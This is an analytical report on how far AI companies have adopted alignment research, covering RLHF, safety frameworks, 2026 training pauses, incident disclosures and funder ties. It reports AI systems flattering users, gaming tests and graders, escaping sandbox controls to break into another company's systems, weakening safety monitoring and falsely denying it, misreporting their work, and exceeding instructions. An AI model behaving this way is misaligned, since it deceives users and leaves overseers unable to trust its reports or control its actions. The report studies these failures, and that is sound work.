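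Contractors who had supplied none of the training data showed much the same preferences as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the people who trained it. It also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of the time against 41%. But it was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it to put helpfulness to the user first.

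Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that OpenAI hinted the original ChatGPT used the same recipe, and that other developers then treated this recipe as the standard for several years.

### Why companies kept it

A company could want RLHF without caring about alignment, because few people will pay for a model that responds to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for any performance that a model loses through alignment training, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Companies that adopted RLHF therefore gave up very little, so their decision is poor evidence of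 what they would sacrifice for alignment.

However, the commercial motive makes adoption better evidence that RLHF improves today's models, because companies have good reason to stop paying for a training step that does nothing. The obvious alternative was to stop after the imitation stage. In a debate under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that imitation worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was conversational and easy to access, and because the public didn't know how good models had already become. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. But that example depends on Microsoft having trained Sydney without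 RLHF, which was an outsider's guess.

In a more direct measurement, contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time. This is a substantial advantage, although the figure comes from the method's own developers.

The four companies did not judge the method independently. Anthropic's adoption adds little evidence to OpenAI's because, as the critic pointed out, many of the same people had worked on the method at both. Google owns DeepMind, where half of the 2017 paper's authors worked. Meta came closest to adopting the method independently, but it had seen ChatGPT succeed by the time it released Llama 2-Chat.

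Better evidence comes from 2024, when most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, switched to direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same kind of comparisons but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, it is far simpler and achieves at least 80% or so of the final performance. These developers dropped most of the original method but kept the comparisons, though they could have dropped those too. That decision supports the central idea that people's choices between answers make a good training signal.

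It is less clear whether alignment researchers were needed to develop RLHF. Christiano thought somebody would have developed it sooner or later, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something as good as ChatGPT anyway. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that RLHF teams with no ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence. If Christiano is right, the method's success shows that alignment researchers had a sound idea, but not that they saw something other engineers would have missed. If the critic is right, the field deserves more credit for the method, but RLHF was also worth more commercially, so companies had a stronger reason to adopt it regardless of their views on alignment.

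### Answers that people misjudge

The method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Casper and colleagues collected evidence that they often can't. In one study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. In another, people watching on a flat screen trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to position itself between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be reaching for the object.

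Comparisons can also mislead when raters recognise quality only some of the time. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are worth 1, and raters always score them correctly. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise score them 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons and training favours it, even though the raters' own scores average 4 for B and 1 for A.

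Casper and colleagues separated problems that better practice could solve from "fundamental" ones, which developers could overcome only by using something other than RLHF. They listed people's inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental, along with the difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. Because of this difference, RLHF rewards a model for sounding confident when it is wrong.

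They observe that developers usually judge a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people whether they like the result. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so people will probably miss the same errors in testing that they missed in training. A company could therefore adopt RLHF and be entirely satisfied with it without knowing about these failures.

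OpenAI had an experience of this sort in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was released. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response.

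The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

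OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is better evidence than any number of adoptions for alignment researchers' prediction that models trained on approval would flatter people, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to confirm it. Casper and colleagues had listed the problem two years earlier. The withdrawal also shows that a company can reverse a bad decision within days when the failure is obvious to anyone who reads the answers. If users had been unable to recognise the fault, the update would have passed the same tests and probably stayed in place.

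### Programs that grade models

Human comparisons are now only one part of training. Lambert writes that much of the feedback now comes from AI, with another model making the comparisons in place of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already described this as a successful alternative. The larger change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised in 2025 with its R1 model. In this method, a program gives the reward after checking the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving the recent progress of models that reason at length before answering. According to Lambert, developers still use human preferences, but the industry's attention has moved elsewhere.

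Lambert classifies these rewards as exact, unlike the approximate reward model in RLHF. This is true of a maths problem with a known answer, but for software the reward is only as good as the tests. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites research in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests. It also cites evidence that more capable models can exploit a flawed reward more, sometimes with a sudden jump as capability rises. Its own experiments use a deliberately flawed reward, which a model earns by declaring a statement provable or a program correct, even if the declaration is false and the model shows no proof.

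*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested recent models on 21 text-based games with planted loopholes of four types, such as a bug in the game's logic. Because the researchers had planted the loopholes, they could check directly whether a model had used one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little cheating with many honest wins. But rates of cheating varied widely, and a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

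The general prediction that models will game their grading has held up well, and anyone with access to a model can check it. But researchers cannot yet forecast which model will cheat where, and we would expect a mature field to be able to. This is partly because they rarely know the true reward for an individual answer, so they have to infer cheating from later tests or anecdotes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Its experiments damage the grader in seven ways, each affecting a single stage, to test what models learn from it. So far they cover one kind of task and fairly small models, with 4 billion parameters.

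Even when programs replace people as graders, developers still need to know whether a good score reflects good behaviour. Christiano, the researcher most closely associated with RLHF, later worked on AI safety for the US government and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said in a November 2026 lecture that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. In his interview with Patel that month, he expected better graders and fixes for reward gaming to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

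### Alignment research or product engineering

Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". They acknowledged in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before releasing them, but said the companies' aim was good performance on their own tasks, not progress in aligning general-purpose systems. By this standard, whether the same procedure counts as alignment research or product engineering depends on the company's aim. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguished RLHF as an alignment strategy from RLHF as an engineering tool, and called for closer study of how the two are related.

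Some alignment researchers thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was mostly engineering. They argued that rewarding a machine when a person approves was a very old idea, and that companies would have to make it work anyway to sell their products, so safety researchers should study the problems it would leave unsolved. Christiano defended the work by arguing that someone had to build the simple version before anyone could learn where it fails. Researchers would also need the same machinery for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But he didn't think every improvement to RLHF was progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would help prevent.

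The new alignment organisation Resolution takes a similar position in its founding announcement. It describes RLHF as today's primary alignment technique and credits its leader, Geoffrey Irving, with an important early role in developing it. It also argues that most of the companies' methods work without giving any principled insight into whether or when they will fail. Resolution has an interest in stressing this because it is raising money for a more theoretical approach, but the companies' own results don't provide that insight.

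The dispute also affects how large the field appears to be. A 2025 review by Arb Research, which Coefficient Giving funded, includes this kind of training under the name "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on it. According to the review, the case for it depends on a long list of assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that training for wanted behaviour will also remove unwanted behaviour. Selling a chatbot doesn't test either assumption for systems more capable than today's. The headcount published in 2025 used a narrower definition and found only 90 technical safety staff at four frontier companies. Depending on the definition, companies employ either a small minority of the world's technical alignment researchers or close to half.

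## Safety frameworks and pre-release tests at the frontier companies

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules tying dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required before it continues developing a model or releases it. Following one can mean holding back a model the company has already paid to train. Frameworks should therefore reveal more about how seriously companies take alignment research than their use of RLHF, which improved their products and cost them little. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

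### From the evaluators' proposal to law

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 it was called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded and Open Philanthropy had supported. ARC Evals proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy" stating how capable a model it could handle safely with its existing protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. The group hoped, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), that adopting such a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would recognise danger and react properly. Adoption was thus meant to signal the developer's caution, not that the science behind the thresholds is sound.

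Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea. But ARC Evals proposed the idea and Anthropic implemented a version of it, according to *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. The two organisations had close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked with ARC Evals on the idea that year and is married to Anthropic's president. A few weeks after Anthropic published its policy, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He called them "evaluation-gated scaling" and thought campaigners for a pause in AI development had nothing as concrete to offer.

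OpenAI promised its own safety framework in a statement for the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, and published the framework that December. The government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before the summit, so OpenAI had a political reason to produce one. In the statement, OpenAI also called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent".

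In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments that sixteen companies had signed. The companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, neither of which had any obvious link to the original patrons. However, the commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, and companies that already had frameworks had to do little to meet them. When OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on the promises made at the two summits, it began its account of frontier risk with the framework it had published five months before Seoul.

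The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission and took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy had funded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

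California took a less direct route. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, another organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, Wiener used their report to write SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with capability thresholds and comply with it, but they choose the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't specify when they must stop.

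The proposal, Anthropic's policy, the Seoul commitments, the European code and the Californian law are not five independent endorsements of the same idea. ARC Evals was the source of the idea rather than an adopter, Anthropic was close to ARC Evals, and governments later wrote rules around policies that companies already had. With the invented numbers used earlier, five independent adopters with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of about 10. The true correlation between them is unknown, but if it were 0.6, they would count as about 1.5 adopters and the combined ratio would be only about 2.

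The same idea can easily be counted more than once as it returns to the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's voluntary framework to its legal duties in California and Europe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what company policies have in common, but METR itself proposed such policies.

Newsom's veto is probably the best sign of independent judgement in this history, because it shows that an adopter could refuse. He rejected a strict bill and accepted a milder one that left the hardest decisions to companies. The European drafters also had to answer objections from firms that would have preferred no code. But the officials and experts could only assess whether the rules were clear, practical and politically acceptable. They could not check whether a company would recognise a dangerous model in time, or whether its safeguards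 would then work.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a strength of his company's approach. It may well be good for safety, but it makes adoption weaker evidence that a practice works. A practice that did nothing could still attract recruits, and rivals would have the same reason to copy it.

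### What companies gave up in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The threshold may have influenced this decision, but OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any company would probably have slowed down after that, even without a framework.

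The next decision was more closely tied to alignment research. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to that model, in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

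This is some of the best evidence in favour of the field's tests, since their results led OpenAI to withhold a more capable model that was ready to sell. Still, a programming assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI intended to concentrate on later models that it expected to be more capable still, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision supports the present-method claim that the tests can find faults that matter, but it counts against the company's training methods, which had produced a model with more of those faults.

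A week earlier, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline had found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

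OpenAI had previously made a *safety case* for the training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and this one depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the stricter arrangements that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures are sensible, but they draw more on ordinary computer security than on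 any theory of alignment.

Anthropic announced the longest of the delays on 30 November, having postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

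Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what the delay might cost. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to a securities filing. If all of that growth came from new models, delaying every future release by six weeks would reduce revenue by about 16%, or nearly $3 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The real loss is probably much smaller, because the company continues to sell its existing models and improve them by other means, although the loss could grow if customers left for a competitor.

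Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They had begun trading eleven days earlier, after a share sale that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One morning's price is weak evidence, and some of the rise may have been relief, since rumours of an alarming breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, the rise makes it difficult to argue that the delay was a great sacrifice for the company.

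The delay also did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated a median postponement of only two to three days and thought this was a slight underestimate. The postponement is so short because other research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic will also try a rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept to this rule throughout the period of fastest progress, the forecasters would expect it to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by a median of about four weeks.

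These forecasts measure how much safer the world becomes, not what Anthropic gave up. But they suggest that it gave up little capability, because its researchers could continue to make progress. Moving staff may be a more serious commitment. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

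Anthropic's delay was at least moderately costly, but it isn't independent evidence. The company's founders came from the same circles as the original funders and believed in the dangers before they had a product. OpenAI's decisions are somewhat better evidence because the company could see specific failures in its own models. Neither company has yet committed to a regular schedule of restraint that outsiders can check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in September 2026 that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

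### What the companies' own researchers say about the methods

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the competitive pressure they faced, but did not call it fake.

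Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether current work would lead to one.

The second half of this reply is better evidence than the first. Hubinger had worried about such risks for years, so an outsider can learn little from his estimate about whether the danger is real. Critics have also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to promote its products or win favourable regulation, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Anthropic gains nothing obvious when the person responsible for its alignment research says it has no plan, and he is unusually well placed to know whether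 it has one.

Amodei is more optimistic, and says in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and mockingly calls his position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". Amodei's disagreement with Hubinger matters for judging how mature the field is. If Amodei is right, companies mostly need time and discipline to apply methods that are nearly good enough, whereas on Hubinger's view they would be carefully applying methods that nobody yet expects to work on a superintelligence.

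Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have been similarly frank about one of their methods, the sparse autoencoder. This is a program that separates the activity inside a model into many features, in the hope that people can say what each one represents. In March 2025 the team reported that these features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The gap was particularly clear on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks had complained that interpretability was partly a fashion, and here an adopter compared the fashionable method with a simpler one and changed course. We hope a maturing field will behave this way, although the result leaves the field with one fewer promising tool.

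In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a statement of its priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If good behaviour in training does not reliably carry over to new situations, good results on today's tests are weaker evidence of how a model will behave there.

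The best counterexample comes from the same company's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), which compared several kinds of training material on older Claude models. One kind closely resembled the cases in a test of how a model behaves in fictional dilemmas. Another trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, rather than being tempted to misbehave itself. The paper also tested documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, and stories about AI systems behaving well.

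Training on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to give advice reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice was very different from the test situation. The constitution documents and the stories also helped. This is plausibly because the model had learned reasons it could apply elsewhere, whereas the narrower training had taught it to recognise a type of question.

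The comparison with direct training makes this a stronger result than a high test score alone, because it shows that a model can pass a test without becoming generally better behaved. The result is real progress on a claim about present methods. But Anthropic ran the experiments on its own older models, and the most striking figure comes from one test. The result is also compatible with the interpretability team's statement seven months later. Some kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations and many do not, and researchers do not yet seem able to reliably predict which will.

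### OpenAI's incident reports

By the middle of October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six that the company released in September, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

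The Hugging Face break-in matches what alignment researchers had predicted particularly closely. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The software model that edits its own tests shows the same failure on a smaller scale.

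These reports are good evidence for the problem claim because people can accept them without trusting the field. They embarrassed OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them. Outsiders can also confirm some of them. KSL reported that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations have their own records. The agents' motives are debatable. OpenAI thought that the agents that weakened its monitoring might have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation. But the prediction is only that a model will pursue a score or a task by means its developers didn't want, which it can do without intending harm.

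The reports cannot show how well the remedies work, because they contain only the incidents that OpenAI detected and chose to publish. The published list would look the same whether its monitoring had caught 19 incidents out of 20 or 19 out of 2,000. To judge how reliable the monitoring is, outsiders would need to know how many incidents it missed, which they could perhaps estimate by planting known violations and counting how many it catches. They would also need to know how many tasks the agents performed in total. A fall in the number of reports would not necessarily mean that training had improved, since the models might have become better at avoiding notice.

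### The charge of safety-washing

Critics use "safety-washing" to mean presenting something else, such as publicity or ordinary product improvement, as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this charge measurable. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them statistically into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety test tracked that capability score.

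"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capabilities. These included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore report better results on such a test just by training a larger model. Other tests, including some measures of bias, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models tended to be more dangerous. The paper recommended that safety researchers concentrate on tests that general progress does not improve automatically.

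A defender of the companies can reply that an improvement can be real even if it correlates with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users benefit, and it is useful to know that this problem shrinks without special effort. The correlation may also arise partly because developers tend to put more safety training, as well as more computing power, into their largest models. This is a fair defence of the tests as measures of how models behave, but a weaker defence of alignment research, which should get credit only for improvements that would not have happened without it.

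This objection doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on honesty and on staying within its instructions, so the tests weren't measuring general ability. OpenAI probably wasn't acting only for publicity either, since it cancelled a product, though it gained some credit for caution at a time when reports of misbehaving agents had damaged its reputation.

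The companies' most insistent critics are often inside the field. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety took part in the safety-washing study. It also organised a coalition that, Nolan reported, declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

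## Shared founders and funders: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up alignment research more fully than most of their competitors, but both had early ties to the field's funders. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI and took a seat on its board when OpenAI was still a small non-profit. Later, the people behind three of the field's largest funders invested in Anthropic before it had a product. If these ties explain why the two companies adopted the research, companies with weaker ties should have adopted less of it.

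### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its $30 million grant, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years, as the start of a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where he saw promising work to do.

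OpenAI and Open Philanthropy already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its announcement. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two companies most worth working with, but it did not say whether it had consulted Amodei and Christiano.

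OpenAI was already interested in safety before the grant. It had approached Open Philanthropy first, looking for money for safety research, and it had other large sources of income. OpenAI also originally wanted to distribute advanced AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous, though by 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

Open Philanthropy hoped that working closely with a leading AI company would raise the "general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk". It also expected safety research to become a better career for leading researchers. Anyone who treats OpenAI's early safety work as a sign that the field had become respectable is therefore citing a result that the main donor sought. A sincere donor would have sought it whether or not the research was sound, so OpenAI's early adoption is only weak evidence of soundness,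 with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The size of the grant is also weak evidence of the donor's confidence, since Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made the point more harshly. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but he thought it too small to matter much to OpenAI. He inferred that OpenAI must be gaining a reputation as a safety venture, and called the arrangement "mutual validation". This is a guess about OpenAI's motives, and $10 million a year may have been more useful to a non-profit than he assumed. But his account of the donor's motives is close to what Open Philanthropy itself had written about legitimacy.

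### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, left and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them by June, according to *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021). *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that all seven people the company counts as founders came from OpenAI and wanted to build a company that more clearly put safety first.

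Anthropic's first investors were largely people who already paid for alignment research. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led its $124 million round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's Dustin Moskovitz also invested (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, and Tallinn invested again. Some investors, such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were exceptions, but the lead investors in these two rounds, which totaled $704 million, were both major donors to the field.

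Karnofsky, too, had moved to Anthropic by 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists him among the people involved in safety there. Alignment researchers and their donors set up Anthropic in part to do alignment research, so it is misleading to count it as a company that examined the research and decided to adopt it.

Anthropic has since outgrown these ties. It had about 40 employees when it announced the second round and has about 5,300 now. Arb Research's list of its investors includes Amazon, Google, BlackRock and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, none of which depends on Open Philanthropy for its money or its opinions. These investors examined the company to judge whether it would make money, so their investment supports only present-method claims.

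Anthropic's founders have a reasonable reply to the charge that they were never independent. They left senior jobs at OpenAI to start a smaller competitor, and in 2021 they could not have known it would succeed. People rarely take such risks for a belief they only pretend to hold. They were also well placed to form that belief, because some of them had worked on GPT-3, on how models improve with scale, and on learning from human preferences.

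This is some evidence, since informed people who act on a belief at their own risk are more likely to be right than people who only state it. But it comes from inside the field. Amodei had been advising Open Philanthropy for at least four years, so his belief and the donor's are hardly independent evidence. The bet also paid off for reasons that had little to do with alignment. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors paid $83 a share, which made the founders' holdings worth about $140 billion. Someone who expected rapid progress in AI and thought alignment would be easy could have made the same bet and become just as rich.

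The founders' later decisions may be more informative, because they now have a fortune to lose. Under the governance plan described in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force the company to put profit first, so if it does, that will mostly be the founders' choice.

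### When an adopter becomes a patron

The money may soon flow the other way, from the companies to the field. Resolution, whose only current funder is Coefficient Giving, expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's newly wealthy shareholders may bring an "enormous influx of philanthropic capital". The possible sums are far larger than anything alignment research has received so far, but almost none has been paid, and nobody has said how much will go to safety research.

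Anthropic's largest commitment is the Public Benefit Fund, to which it has contributed 5% of its shares. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares, and it has not announced when the fund will start giving money away. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. It also explains that research on safety and interpretability will stay inside the company because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This is sensible, but Anthropic is also acknowledging that it would have a business reason to do some of this research even if it had no larger fears about AI.

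Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches each share they give with up to three more. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the employees' pledges, the matching shares and the fund would together be worth roughly $136 billion at the offering price. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the same price. But Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs.

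Anthropic has actually paid very little by comparison. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending and does not fund research. Canelakes also lists three other gifts, none of them for alignment research: $50 million promised to charities in the San Francisco area, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes; $200 million committed to work on AI's effects on jobs; and $150 million for placing young workers in non-profits.

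The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also mostly on paper. It owns 26% of OpenAI's business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Its best-documented grants are $40.5 million for community organisations in its first round and another $50 million, described in its *Supporting Communities* (2026), for 163 local services, arts groups and news organisations.

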